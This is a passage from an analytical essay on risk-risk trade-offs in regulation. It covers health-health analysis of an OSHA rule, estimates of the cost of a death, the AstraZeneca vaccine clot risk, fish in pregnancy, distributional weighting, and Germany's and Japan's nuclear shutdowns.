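On those figures, the rule would cause 9 to 14 more deaths a year than it prevented. MacRae told OSHA to study the problem before he would resume the review.

He took the $7.5 million from a separate opinion by Judge Stephen Williams in *UAW v. OSHA* (1991), a case about a rule that makes employers disable machines while workers service them. The court held that OSHA could reasonably weigh costs against benefits in safety rules of this kind. Williams added that an agency that ignored costs might not be protecting workers, because safety rules reduce incomes and so "may exact a cost in human lives". Williams relied on a 1990 study by the decision scientist Ralph Keeney and also mentioned its figure of $12 million.

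MacRae seems to have mixed dollars from different years. *Death by Regulation* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2017) lists Keeney's upper estimate as $7.25 million in 1980 dollars. Consumer prices rose by about 70 per cent between 1980 and 1992, so the figure should have been about $12.3 million, which implies 13 deaths a year instead of 22. Thirteen is the top of OSHA's range for deaths prevented, so correcting for inflation removes most of the net loss.

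In response to the letter, twelve Democratic senators wrote to President Bush to protest what they called a "dangerous" and "cruelly insensitive" action, according to Reason's *Regulation* (1992). Senator John Glenn called MacRae's argument an "Alice-in-Wonderland type claim" and asked GAO to investigate. OSHA thought the evidence highly speculative but invited public comments on it, and OMB backed down. In July an appeals court struck down the 1989 limits that OSHA wanted to extend to these industries, because the agency had not justified the limit for each substance separately. OSHA never completed the extension.

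GAO's report, also published that July, was highly critical. OMB officials told GAO they had not applied any model and had only "raised questions". Keeney said he had wanted to draw attention to a possible effect, not to set a threshold. He thought OMB had misapplied his model, though he agreed with what it was trying to do.

One of GAO's objections was weak. GAO divided the $145 million cost to the construction industry by five million workers and argued that the result, $29 each a year, was too little to seriously affect anyone's health. But OSHA expected the rule to prevent only 7 to 11 deaths among the same workers, or about two per million. Both effects are too small for any one worker to notice, so an analyst who ignores the health effect of the cost for that reason should also ignore the deaths prevented.

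GAO's legal objection was better. For toxic substances, the law requires OSHA to protect workers as far as is feasible, and two appeals courts had read a 1981 Supreme Court decision as forbidding cost-benefit analysis in such cases. *UAW v. OSHA* concerned machinery, so it did not settle the question for toxic substances. GAO concluded that OMB had done a cost-benefit analysis under another name. Broughel and Viscusi reply that health-health analysis measures its results in deaths, not dollars, and so can help where a statute bars cost-benefit analysis. They are right about the units, but the method still sets a maximum cost per life saved, and a court could reasonably see that as the kind of limit Congress had ruled out.

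### Two ways to estimate the cost of a death

The *cut-off* is the loss of income that causes one death. A rule that costs more than this for each life it saves raises total deaths.

Keeney estimated the cut-off directly, by comparing death rates at different incomes. By GAO's reading of his curve, about 9 in 1,000 men with a family income of $15,000 died each year, compared with about 8 in 1,000 at $20,000. If 1,000 families with incomes of $20,000 each lost $5,000, they would lose $5 million in total and one more man would die each year. Above $20,000 the curve was nearly flat, so the same loss would cause far fewer deaths among richer families. Keeney's estimates of the cut-off ranged from $3.14 million to $7.25 million, depending on who paid.

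In 1994 Viscusi derived the cut-off indirectly, from what people will pay for safety. Economists use the term *value of a statistical life* for the total amount people would pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. If a million people would each pay $9.40 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, the value is $9.4 million. Viscusi's model assumes that people buy safety until more of it is no longer worth the price to them. At that point, cutting their combined spending on safety by $9.4 million causes one expected death.

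When people lose income, they cut many kinds of spending, and only part of the cut falls on safety. The cut-off is therefore:

cut-off = value of a statistical life ÷ share of each extra dollar of income that people spend on reducing risk

If the share is 10 per cent, the cut-off is $94 million ($9.4 million ÷ 0.10). If a million people each lose $94, each will spend $9.40 less on safety, and one of them will die as a result. The full model also allows for people who spend less of their own money on safety because a rule already protects them, much as in the lulling effect.

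Broughel and Viscusi used spending on health care to estimate the share. They put health care at 10.9 to 17.8 per cent of income and assumed that a 10 per cent rise in income increases health spending by 7 per cent. The share of each extra dollar is then between 7.6 and 12.5 per cent, which gives a cut-off between $75 million and $123 million.

In 1999 Lutter, Morrall and Viscusi added risky habits, such as smoking and heavy drinking, to the model because they believed these become more common as incomes fall. This lowered the cut-off to $15 million. Broughel and Viscusi later left these habits out because the evidence was mixed. One study, for example, found that people smoked more when a tax credit raised their incomes.

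| Estimate | Method | Original figure | In 2015 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeney (1990) | Direct | $3.1–7.3 million (1980 dollars) | $8–19 million |
| Viscusi (1994) | Indirect | $50 million (1990 dollars) | $85 million |
| Chapman and Hariharan (1994) | Direct, allowing for earlier health | $12.2 million (1990 dollars) | $21 million |
| Lutter, Morrall and Viscusi (1999) | Indirect, with risky habits | $15 million (1990 dollars) | $25 million |
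| Broughel and Viscusi (2017) | Indirect | $75–123 million (2015 dollars) | $75–123 million |
| Broughel and Viscusi (2021), in *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* | Indirect | $83–134 million (2019 dollars) | $77–124 million |

Inflation accounts for much of the apparent rise in the cut-off from about $7 million to over $100 million. In constant dollars, the midpoint of the 2021 range is still about five times Keeney's upper figure. Most of that gap comes from the change of method, since Viscusi's first indirect estimate was already $85 million.

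The indirect method has the clear advantage of avoiding a cut-off as low as $19 million. With a value of a statistical life of $9.4 million, that cut-off implies that people spend half of every extra dollar on reducing risk, which is hard to believe. But the indirect figure is probably too high. Broughel and Chambers (2021), in *Federal Regulation and Mortality in the 50 States*, point out that health care spending leaves out the safety people buy through their housing, food and cars. People may also give little weight to risks many years ahead. The 2022 version of Broughel and Chambers's study put the cut-off at only $38.6 million in 2019 dollars, according to ASAHP's *Federal Regulation and Mortality in the 50 States*.

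### The OSHA rule again

In 2019 dollars, the air-contaminants rule would have cost about $297 million a year. At one death per $108.5 million in costs, the midpoint of the 2021 range, the rule would cause about 2.7 deaths a year (297 ÷ 108.5). It would also prevent 8 to 13 deaths a year, for a net saving of about 5 to 10 lives, which reverses OMB's verdict.

At $38.6 million, the cost would cause 7.7 deaths, and the rule would save between almost none and 5 lives. In the 2015 dollars of the table, the rule breaks even at a cut-off between $21 million and $34 million, depending on how many deaths it prevents. The direct estimates are at or below the bottom of that range and the purely indirect ones are far above it, so whether the rule passes depends on the method used. These calculations leave out the 31,000 illnesses.

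Most life-saving rules are less sensitive to the choice. Broughel and Viscusi looked at nine air-pollution rules whose average cost per life saved ranged from $200,000 to $24 million, all far below their cut-off. They stress that the benefits are uncertain and that some of the rules might save nobody. This uncertainty is mainly about how much the rules reduce the target risk, not about how many deaths their cost causes.

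### Whether lower incomes cause the deaths

Illness reduces earnings, so some people in Keeney's data were poor because they were sick. Education and upbringing affect both income and health. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis, Risk-Risk Analysis, and Other ‘Cost-Benefit Cousins’* adds that health and wealth may both depend on conditions that regulation tries to provide. Chapman and Hariharan allowed for people's earlier health and still found an effect. But when Kerry Smith and colleagues added more controls to a comparison of countries, the effect fell to a tenth of its size and was no longer statistically significant.

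Windfalls give better evidence because illness does not cause them. Cesarini and colleagues found in 2016 that winning the lottery had no detectable effect on deaths among Swedish adults, although an earlier Swedish study had found that winners were less likely to die. A change in American pension law gave people born before 1917 larger payments than those born just afterwards, and the group with more money had a higher death rate. But in counties where a Native American casino opened, mortality fell by about 2 per cent after four or more years.

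Broughel and Viscusi reply that most studies that find no effect follow adults for only a few years, whereas poverty may do most of its damage in childhood and take decades to show. This is plausible, but it makes the size of the effect very hard to check. They also cite evidence that health insurance saves lives. In one experiment, the American tax authority wrote to 3.9 million people chosen at random from a larger group who had paid a penalty for being uninsured. Those who were sent the letter were more likely to take out insurance than those who were not, and the middle-aged among them were less likely to die. This supports one step in the argument, that health spending can prevent deaths among the uninsured, but it does not show how much health spending an average family gives up when a rule raises prices.

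Broughel and Chambers looked for the effect of regulation itself and found that a 1 per cent increase in federal regulation raised a state's score on an index of deaths from chronic conditions by 0.53 to 1.35 per cent. The index ranks states on a 100-point scale, so this is not a percentage rise in deaths. They had only four years of data, and heavily regulated industries may be concentrated in states where people are less healthy for other reasons. They acknowledge that earlier research had not established how much the effect matters in practice.

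### Whose income falls

When a builder buys exhaust fans, the country loses whatever else the people who make the fans could have made. Critics ask why anyone should be poorer, since the money goes to those people. Their objection is stronger in a recession, when some of the fan makers might otherwise have had no work. It is also right about payments that use up no labour or materials, such as fines. A fine moves money from one person to another, so an analyst who counts it as lost income will overstate the deaths.

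A rule can also raise incomes. OSHA expected its rule to prevent 12,000 illnesses a year that would have kept people off work. If lost wages cause deaths, then the wages workers keep by staying healthy prevent deaths, and OMB should have subtracted those wages from the rule's cost.

The number of deaths a cost causes also depends on who pays it. Sunstein cites a study by Chapman and Hariharan which found that a cost causes about half as many deaths when it falls on the richest fifth of Americans as when it falls on the poorest fifth. The economists Paul Portney and Robert Stavins argued in 1994 that only large losses, such as losing a job, are likely to damage health. Keeney found in 1997 that concentrating a cost on one industry or spreading it across society made little difference to the total number of deaths. But his model assumes that small losses do proportionate harm, so his finding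 isn't evidence that they do.

### Counting the same loss twice

In Viscusi's model, at least, the cost of a rule in a cost-benefit analysis already includes these deaths. When a million people each lose $94, the analyst records a cost of $94 million. That sum includes the $9.40 each person would have spent on safety, which is the value they place on the protection they lose. Adding $9.4 million for the resulting death counts the same loss twice and overstates the cost by 10 per cent.

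Broughel and Viscusi suggest including deaths caused by a rule's cost in estimates of both net risk and net benefits. Including them in net risk is sound, because a net-risk test does not otherwise count the rule's cost. Including them in net benefits is justified only if people underestimate how much their spending protects them, so that the dollar figure for the cost leaves out some of the harm.

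The health-health test is also less strict than a cost-benefit test. With the numbers above, a rule whose only benefit is saving lives fails a cost-benefit test if it costs more than $9.4 million per life saved, but it fails the health-health test only above $94 million. Health-health analysis is therefore useful mainly for finding extremely expensive rules. American agencies rarely use it, and the Mercatus Center notes that their analyses typically leave out deaths caused by regulatory costs.

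### Slower growth from AI

The same reasoning can support a claim that slowing AI development causes deaths by delaying economic growth. A calculation from the 1990s shows how easily such a claim can mislead. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Risks of Risk Regulation* took $670 billion as the yearly cost of all federal regulation, assumed one death per $10 million and concluded that regulation might cause 64,700 deaths a year. It did not subtract the deaths that regulation prevents. Even without that subtraction, the estimate falls to about 10,000 at the 2021 cut-off, after adjusting for inflation.

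An estimate for AI would have to start with the income lost because of a particular delay, measured against the baseline. The loss is smaller if other developers would have filled the gap, and much smaller if the delay postpones growth by a year rather than lowering it permanently. The analyst then needs to know how much of the lost income would have reached households, and which ones. Profits for wealthy shareholders would prevent few deaths, but income for poor families could prevent more, especially in poor countries, to which American cut-offs do not apply. The estimate would also have to subtract deaths from the job losses that faster automation would have caused.

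Even when the lost income is known, the estimated number of deaths varies widely with the cut-off used. A delay that costs Americans $100 billion in one year, in 2019 dollars, implies about 920 deaths at $108.5 million per death, 2,600 at $38.6 million and nearly 5,000 at Keeney's upper figure. The analyst should separately estimate deaths from a specific effect of the delay, such as the later arrival of a new drug, and should not count the income from that drug again. Evidence about a single price, such as the price of electricity, can also be firmer than a general cut-off.

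These deaths should be counted separately from catastrophic risk. A loss of income should not count as changing the chance of a catastrophe unless someone can show how it would, for instance by making a war more likely. Adding the two together would also hide which part of the total depends on a disputed conversion from dollars to deaths.

Governments can also keep the delay and prevent the deaths that lower incomes would cause. Broughel and Viscusi cite an estimate that expanding public health insurance in several American states prevented deaths at a cost of $327,000 to $867,000 each, in 2007 dollars. At the higher figure, preventing 920 deaths would cost about $1 billion, or 1 per cent of the income lost in the example. An analyst can leave those deaths out of the count only if a government spends that money, and should not assume that it will.

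## Adding up risks that differ in kind and in who bears them

The deaths a rule prevents and the deaths its cost may lead to can at least be counted in the same unit. Comparison is harder when a decision replaces cancers with car crashes, or moves a danger from one group of people to another. The analyst then has to choose a unit and decide how much to rely on the total.

### How the unit can reverse a verdict

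Sunstein imagines a regulation that saves thirteen children and puts fifteen elderly people at risk. Suppose the fifteen die, each losing ten years of life, and each child gains 70 years. The analyst values each life at $10 million and counts each year the elderly people lose as 0.7 of a healthy year because they are in poor health.

| Unit | Saved | Lost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 13 | 15 | Fails |
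| Life-years | 910 | 150 | Passes |
| Quality-adjusted life-years | 910 | 105 | Passes |
| Money, at one value per life | $130 million | $150 million | Fails |

Valuing deaths in money leads to the same conclusion as counting them, because a single value per life only multiplies the death count. A *quality-adjusted life-year* is a year of life weighted for health, where 1 is full health and 0 is death. The weighting barely matters here, but it lets an analyst count illness as well as death. If a side effect kills nobody but lowers the health weight of 1,000 people by 0.1 for five years, the population loses 500 quality-adjusted life-years.

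Sunstein prefers this unit and thinks the regulation may well be worthwhile. But the unit has the serious drawback that extending a disabled person's life counts for less than extending the life of someone without a disability. Counting life-years also favours the young, which many people reject. In an alternative estimate for an air-pollution bill, the EPA valued the lives of people over 70 at 37 per cent less than other lives. Critics called this the "senior death discount", and in May 2003 the agency's head promised not to use such adjustments in its decisions.

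An analyst can account for differences between kinds of death by valuing each in money, at what people would pay to avoid it. Sunstein cites surveys in which people said they would pay much more to prevent a death from cancer than a sudden, unforeseen one. He puts limited trust in such answers because people in similar surveys often offer about the same sum to save very different numbers of animals.

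The calculation is worth doing in more than one unit. If the verdict stays the same, nobody has to settle which unit is right. If it changes, as it does for the children and the elderly people, the decision depends on a value judgement about age, and the decision-maker should say so.

### What else to weigh

Wiener lists the features he and Graham use to compare risks: probability, severity, the number of people exposed, uncertainty, the type of harm, timing and fairness of distribution. An analyst can multiply the first three to get an expected total, but must judge the others separately.

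Timing can matter as much as the unit. Suppose a ban prevents 100 cancer deaths 30 years from now and causes 50 deaths in accidents this year. The ban passes if all deaths count equally. If the analyst discounts later deaths by 3 per cent a year, the 100 count as about 41 (100 ÷ 1.03³⁰) and the ban fails. Discounting clearly makes sense for money, which people can invest, but it is much less clear that a death matters less because it happens later.

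Sunstein points out that people care about more than the number of deaths, including whether the victims chose the risk, whether the death is one people particularly dread, and whether the danger could become a catastrophe or fall on future generations. He considers this rational unless it comes from a factual mistake or a refusal to accept that trade-offs exist. He advises starting from the experts' totals and then adjusting them.

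A break-even value shows how heavily one kind of risk must be weighted against another for a rule to pass. If a rule prevents 100 deaths from a danger that others impose and causes 120 among people who knowingly take a risk, it passes only if an imposed death counts at least 1.2 times as much as a chosen one. Publishing the totals before and after weighting lets readers work out the result under a different weight.

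### The AstraZeneca vaccine

In March 2021 regulators were investigating a rare reaction to AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, in which people developed blood clots and had low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. Britain's medicines regulator had 91 reports by the end of the month, according to MHRA's *COVID-19 vaccines* (2021). The regulator considered 80 of them confirmed, probable or possible, and 23 of the 91 patients had died. The clots seemed more common in younger people, who were also the least likely to become seriously ill with COVID-19.

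The Winton Centre, a University of Cambridge group that worked on explaining risk to the public, compared the clots with the intensive-care admissions that the vaccine would prevent. Members of the group wrote in the BMJ's *Putting risks into context* (2021) that they chose intensive care because it would probably feel about as serious as the clots. The table shows the figures per 100,000 people vaccinated from the Winton Centre's *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021), with the benefits counted over 16 weeks.

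| Age | Admissions prevented, low infection | Admissions prevented, medium infection | Admissions prevented, high infection | Serious clots caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 6.9 | 1.1 |
| 30–39 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 24.9 | 0.8 |
| 40–49 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 51.5 | 0.5 |
| 50–59 | 10.5 | 31.0 | 95.6 | 0.4 |
| 60–69 | 14.1 | 41.3 | 127.7 | 0.2 |

The low level is 2 new infections per 10,000 people a day, roughly the British rate in March. The medium level is 6, as in February, and the high level is 20, as at the winter peak.

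At the peak, the vaccine would have prevented about six intensive-care admissions for every clot it caused, even among people in their twenties. By March infections were much rarer, but the injection carried the same one-time clot risk, so the verdict for the youngest group changed. On these figures, the break-even infection rate for people in their twenties is just under 3 per 10,000 a day. At the March rate, the vaccine would need about 22 weeks to prevent as many admissions as it caused clots (1.1 ÷ 0.8 × 16).

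The Winton Centre warned that protection lasts longer than 16 weeks. Its table also leaves out long COVID, hospital stays outside intensive care and the protection of other people, so it understates the benefit.

However, the choice of unit may overstate it. About a quarter of the patients in the clot reports had died. If one in ten COVID-19 patients in their twenties who went into intensive care died, then at the medium infection level the vaccine would cause 0.28 deaths per 100,000 people in that age group and prevent 0.22. It would cause more deaths than it prevented, even though it would prevent twice as many serious illnesses as it caused.

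The availability of other vaccines mattered more than either problem. Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines had shown no sign of causing these clots, so a young person who could get one immediately had little reason to accept the extra risk. Someone who had to wait would be unprotected in the meantime. At the March infection rate, avoiding the clots would justify waiting up to 22 weeks for someone in their twenties, nearly five weeks for someone in their thirties, about ten days for someone in their forties and less than two days for someone in their sixties.

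Official advice followed this pattern. The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), which advises Britain's health departments, had already delayed its final advice on healthy adults under 50 while it waited for better evidence. Its chair explains in *Third Witness Statement of Wei Shen Lim* (Lim, 2025) that the delay in effect paused the roll-out to this group, while vaccination of older and more vulnerable people continued. On 7 April JCVI (2021) advised that healthy adults under 30 should preferably have a different vaccine, if one was available. For everyone aged 30 or over, it said the benefits of prompt vaccination far outweighed the risk.

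In May the JCVI extended the preference to healthy people in their thirties, as long as this did not cause substantial delays. By then infections had fallen to about 0.6 per 10,000 a day, according to Winton Centre's *Latest data from the MHRA on blood clots* (2021). Even at April's clot rates, vaccinating people in their thirties would have prevented about as many admissions as it caused clots over 16 weeks (0.8 of each). The clot estimate had also risen from about 4 per million doses to 10.5 per million in a month, with 242 reports by 28 April, according to Specialist Pharmacy Service's *JCVI advises on COVID-19 vaccine for people aged under 40*.

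The European Medicines Agency set no age limit for the AstraZeneca vaccine in April. The Week's *The AstraZeneca blood clot risk in context* gives one explanation: people in the rest of Europe were more likely to catch the virus at the time. Two regulators can apply the same method to the same clot data and still reach different conclusions, because the vaccine's benefit depends on local conditions.

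### Fish in pregnancy

The vaccine comparison assumes that a clot is about as bad as a stay in intensive care. The FDA did not need such an assumption when it assessed the effects of eating fish during pregnancy. Fish contains methylmercury, which can harm a baby's developing brain, and nutrients such as omega-3 fatty acids, which help the brain develop. Both effects fall on the same child, and the agency could measure both in IQ points.

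*Net effects explains the benefits to children from maternal fish consumption* (2023) recounts that the FDA at first looked only at the harm from eating fish. In 2001 it advised pregnant women to limit how much fish they ate, relying largely on a study of mothers whose mercury came mainly from pilot whale, which contains far more mercury than most fish.

For its later assessment, the FDA estimated the harm from mercury and the benefit from fish separately, then combined them. In a draft, it said this approach was new for the agency, which usually estimated only the risk from a hazard. Food Politics' *The FDA’s fish advisory for pregnant women* quotes the final version's estimate that the fish American mothers ate raised their children's IQ by an average of nearly 0.7 points (95 per cent interval 0.39 to 1.37). *The 2014 FDA assessment of commercial fish* (2015) puts the possible gain at 3.3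 points by age nine if a pregnant woman eats 8 to 12 ounces of fish a week, which is more than most American women ate.

The whole interval is above zero, but it covers only the uncertainty that the FDA built into its model, and the model itself could be wrong. Women who eat more fish take in more mercury and more omega-3 together, so each can hide the effect of the other. If researchers don't separate the two effects well, they will underestimate both the harm and the benefit. EWG, an environmental campaign group, argues that the FDA's methods for separating them were less sophisticated than those in recent studies, and that its conclusions don't match what those studies found. Food Politics adds that low levels of mercury may do more damage than the agency assumed. For the average gain to disappear, mercury would have to lower the average child's IQ by about 0.7 points more than the FDA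 estimated.

An average over all fish is also a poor guide to any one species. Swordfish contains roughly 45 times as much mercury as salmon, so a woman who often eats swordfish could harm her child even though the average effect is good. The draft warned that readers could not turn its results into advice about particular fish.

IQ also leaves out effects such as deaths from heart disease and stroke. The FDA's 2009 draft had estimated those as well, but FDA's *Quantitative Assessment of the Net Effects on Fetal Neurodevelopment* (2014) revised only the estimates for children's development and left the others in draft. A common scale makes subtraction easy, but it can lead an analyst to ignore effects it doesn't measure.

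### Gains for some people and losses for others

A lower total risk is good for a person who faces both risks, but when the risks fall on different people, it can hide a transfer of risk from some to others. Suppose Britain had given the AstraZeneca vaccine to 100,000 people in each of the five age groups at the March infection level. In total, the vaccinations would have prevented 33.8 intensive-care admissions and caused 3 clots. The overall result is excellent, but people in their twenties would have had 1.1 clots in exchange for 0.8 admissions prevented.

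Some people accept such a transfer of risk. On 1 April the vaccination committee discussed adults under 40 who lived with someone with a weak immune system. According to the minutes Lim quotes, these adults "were being vaccinated for the benefit of someone else" and so needed very clear information about the risk. The committee agreed to keep offering them the AstraZeneca vaccine. Six days later, as a precaution, it preferred a different vaccine for those under 30. A family living next to a new waste incinerator usually has not agreed to the risk, unlike a person who takes a small risk to protect a sick parent.

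Sen (1994), in a passage of *Freedoms and Needs* that Sunstein quotes, objects to any method that simply "matches death for death" regardless of how the deaths come about. Suppose a police force could prevent ten murders a year with tactics that kill nine bystanders. Total deaths would fall by one, but few people would call this even a small improvement in public safety, because the police would have killed the bystanders.

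The legal scholar Gregory Keating (2018) points out in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* that it can be right to cut off a person's limb to save their life, because the same person bears the loss and gets the benefit. He thinks cost-benefit analysis goes wrong by treating a whole society like that one patient, when some people suffer devastating injuries and others profit. He also gives avoiding harm priority over providing benefits, because death and disability take away people's basic ability to act and few benefits add anything comparable. He therefore defends laws that demand more safety than a comparison of costs and benefits would justify.

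This priority is a good reason not to trade injuries for money or convenience. It helps less in a risk-risk comparison because both sides involve serious harm, and the people a rule saves would otherwise have died too. His point about separate people still applies, since saving one person does nothing for another who dies.

The main reply is that refusing to add up the deaths leaves more people dead. If officials reject a measure that would prevent 50 deaths and cause 20, 30 more people die overall, and the 50 did not agree to that either. People who didn't know which group they would be in would have good reason to choose the lower total. This reply is convincing when risks fall on different people from one decision to the next, so that nearly everyone is safer in the long run. It is much weaker when the same people lose every time, as poor neighbourhoods may if they keep getting incinerators.

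Supporters and critics of adding up different risks can accept each other's evidence. Sunstein wants agencies to show that they do more good than harm, but he also says it is wrong to assume that any two deaths are interchangeable. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette criticised one of his later books for comparing deaths from industrial pollution with deaths from bad diets. She argued that people have a right to choose what they eat, but companies have no right to impose their waste on others. Yet she defends cost-benefit analysis as a necessary part of a decision, as long as it is not the only part.

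### Ways to take account of distribution

A measure might prevent 50 deaths a year among a city's residents but cause 20 among the workers who handle the city's waste. An analyst should at least report the two groups separately, alongside the net figure of 30 fewer deaths. This requires no moral theory and lets the workers see how the measure would affect them, but it doesn't settle whether to go ahead.

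An analyst who wants a single answer can give the workers' deaths extra weight. The measure then passes unless a worker's death counts more than 2.5 times (50 ÷ 20) as much as a resident's. The 2023 version of Circular A-4 similarly let American agencies give more weight to gains and losses among poorer people. The White House removed that option when it restored the 2003 text. Weights are easy to apply, but there is no agreed way to choose them, and an official could pick one to get a preferred result.

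Compensation leaves the number of deaths unchanged but shares the loss more fairly. Hallett, the chair of Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic, applied this reasoning to vaccines in *Module 4 Chair's Statement* (April 2026). She cites an estimate that COVID-19 vaccines had saved almost 450,000 lives in England by March 2023. She concluded that the state must support those injured by the vaccines because it had asked people to be vaccinated partly to protect others. She also concluded that the existing payment scheme was inadequate. The Independent's *Covid inquiry* (2026) reports that the inquiry wants to raise the maximum payment from £120,000 to at least £200,000 and end the rule that a person must be 60 per cent disabled to qualify.

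At 10.5 clot cases per million doses, paying £200,000 for each case would cost about £2.10 a dose. When a measure does this much good overall, those who gain can easily afford to compensate those who lose. But money can't compensate someone who dies, and a promise of payment is worth little if claimants have to fight for it.

The strictest rule requires that no group end up worse off. The measure for the city would then fail unless someone found a way to protect the workers, which gives the decision-maker a strong incentive to look for one. But the rule also blocks any measure that harms a single group, however much others gain. If no other vaccine had existed, a regulator following it would have had to withhold AstraZeneca's from people in their twenties, even if vaccinating them would have saved more of their grandparents. The result also depends on how the analyst draws the groups. Adults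 under 50 as a whole gain from the vaccine at the March infection level, but those in their twenties do not. If the groups are small enough, almost any measure would harm one of them.

### Options that lower both risks

It makes sense to look for an option that avoids the trade-off before choosing units and weights. Wiener calls options that reduce several risks together "risk-superior moves". His example concerns airbags, which saved adults but killed children. Lomasky (2010) notes in *Sudden Impact* that an airbag can inflate at up to 200 miles an hour, which is especially dangerous for a small child in the front seat. Putting children in the back keeps them away from the airbag without reducing the adults' protection.

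If one option causes fewer deaths and fewer illnesses than another in every group, it is better in any of the units above and with any positive weights, so nobody has to decide how many elderly people equal one child. For fish, choosing a different species is an easy improvement. In 2017 the FDA and the EPA sorted fish into "best choices", "good choices" and "choices to avoid", and advised pregnant women to eat two or three servings a week from the first list. A woman who switches from swordfish to salmon gets the nutrients with far less mercury.

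Sharing out the vaccines differently could also help. Suppose clinics have 100,000 doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine and 100,000 of another that protects equally well without causing clots, and must vaccinate 100,000 people in their twenties and 100,000 in their sixties. If they hand out the doses at random, half of each group gets AstraZeneca's, and the expected number of clots is 0.65 (0.55 in the younger group and 0.1 in the older). If only the older group gets it, the number falls to 0.2, and nobody waits longer for protection. The older group is slightly worse off, because its expected clots double from 0.1 to 0.2, but its members would still be far safer than without a vaccine.

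An option that looks superior may have side effects that nobody has listed yet. Within months, regulators linked the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines to heart inflammation, mainly in young men, who were in the age group being steered towards those vaccines. Most cases were mild, so the switch still looked sensible, but this risk had been counted as zero in the April comparison.

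## When one of the risks is a catastrophe

British regulators linked AstraZeneca's vaccine to rare clots within a few months because clinics had given about 20 million doses. Nobody can learn that way about an event that may happen once in a thousand years, or that has never happened. Yet decisions about nuclear power, dangerous pathogens and the climate involve weighing such an event against deaths that occur every year. The formula for net risk is the same, but the estimate for the catastrophe is close to a guess.

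### Germany's nuclear shutdown

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Germany closed eight of its seventeen reactors within months and two more by the end of 2017. The target risk was a nuclear accident, and the main countervailing risk was air pollution from the coal and gas plants that would replace the lost electricity.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated the second of these in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They trained a machine-learning model on data about electricity demand, weather, prices and power plants, then used it to predict how much each plant would have produced every hour with and without the shutdowns.

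Germany lost an average of 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal plants produced 28.5 more, gas plants produced 8.3 more, and net imports rose by 10.2. Using each plant's reported emissions and earlier estimates of the harm such emissions do, Jarvis and colleagues calculated that the extra pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year. A second method, based on pollution monitors near the plants, gave about half the damage, but it counted only people living within 20 kilometres.

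Their main estimate assumes that wind and solar power would have grown just as fast without the shutdowns. But after the decision, Germany raised its renewable target for 2020 from 30 to 35 per cent of electricity. They thought the higher target could account for up to 30 terawatt-hours a year by 2017. If the shutdowns caused some of that growth, they caused less coal burning and fewer deaths than in the main estimate.

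The 2020 paper put the total cost at $12 billion a year, including $8.7 billion for the deaths. In the 2022 journal version, the range is €3–8 billion.

The benefit is much harder to estimate. *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2020) reports current estimates of around $3 per megawatt-hour for the cost of accidents and waste. For 53 terawatt-hours that is about $160 million a year, so the shutdowns would cost 75 times as much as they saved. The commentary adds that the benefit depends on which accident probabilities the analyst chooses.

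An analyst who distrusts those probabilities can instead calculate how often accidents would have to happen to justify the closures. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that Fukushima will cost $330–750 billion over forty years. If a German accident cost $750 billion, closing the reactors at a cost of $12 billion a year would be justified only if they would otherwise have caused an accident about every 62 years (750 ÷ 12). Eight or nine of them would have been running at any one time, so that is one accident per 530 reactor-years. By 2017 the world had run reactors for roughly 17,000 reactor-years and had two accidents on this scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or one per 8,500 reactor-years.

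Fukushima may not be the worst case, however, because much of its fallout blew out to sea and Germany is densely populated. In 2011 Versicherungsforen Leipzig, an insurance consultancy working for Germany's renewable energy association, put the damage from a very severe accident at about €6 trillion.

| Damage from one accident | Yearly cost of the shutdowns | Accident rate at which they break even |
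|---|---|---|
| $750 billion | $12 billion | One per 530 reactor-years |
| €6 trillion | €8 billion | One per 6,400 reactor-years |
| €6 trillion | €3 billion | One per 17,000 reactor-years |

The world's actual rate lies between the last two rows. This does not show that the shutdowns were a good decision, because the association had an interest in a high figure, most accidents would do far less damage than the worst one, and Germany did not use Chernobyl's type of reactor. But the result is much less certain than a ratio of 75 to 1 suggests, and almost all the uncertainty comes from the size and frequency of one event.

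Counting deaths gives a firmer answer, because the shutdowns then fail a net-risk test by a wide margin, even if the pollution estimate is several times too high. At the past worldwide accident rate, the closed reactors would have an accident about once in 1,000 years. That accident would have to kill 1.1 million people to match 1,100 pollution deaths a year. Estimates of Chernobyl's eventual toll run from about 4,000, for the most exposed groups, to about 60,000. The shutdowns do better when the harm is measured in money, because most of the damage from a nuclear accident is abandoned land, lost homes and a crippled economy, which a count of expected deaths doesn't include.

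Steffi Lemke, the minister responsible for nuclear safety when Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023, defended the decision because a catastrophic accident cannot be ruled out at any plant (Lemke 2023). This is true, but it amounts to an added-risk test with a limit of zero. Her other main argument, that wind and solar power are safer and cheaper, compares nuclear power with wind and solar rather than with coal. Germany could have used its new wind and solar power to close coal plants first and reactors later, which would have kept the accident risk for longer but avoided many of the deaths from coal.

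### Japan after Fukushima

Japan gradually stopped all its reactors after the Fukushima accident and burned more imported fuel, which raised electricity prices by up to 38 per cent in some regions. *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) found that people responded by using less electricity, and that more of them died in very cold weather. A 2019 version of the paper estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28 per cent of the population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, there were about 1,100 extra deaths a year nationwide.

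*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a Cato Institute summary of the research, gives 1,232 deaths from the Fukushima evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation, and says that the halt in nuclear power probably killed more people than the accident. This is the wrong comparison. The benefit of stopping the other reactors was the chance of preventing another accident, since it could not save anyone from the one that had already happened. The abstract of the published version of the research no longer claims that the halt killed more people than the accident.

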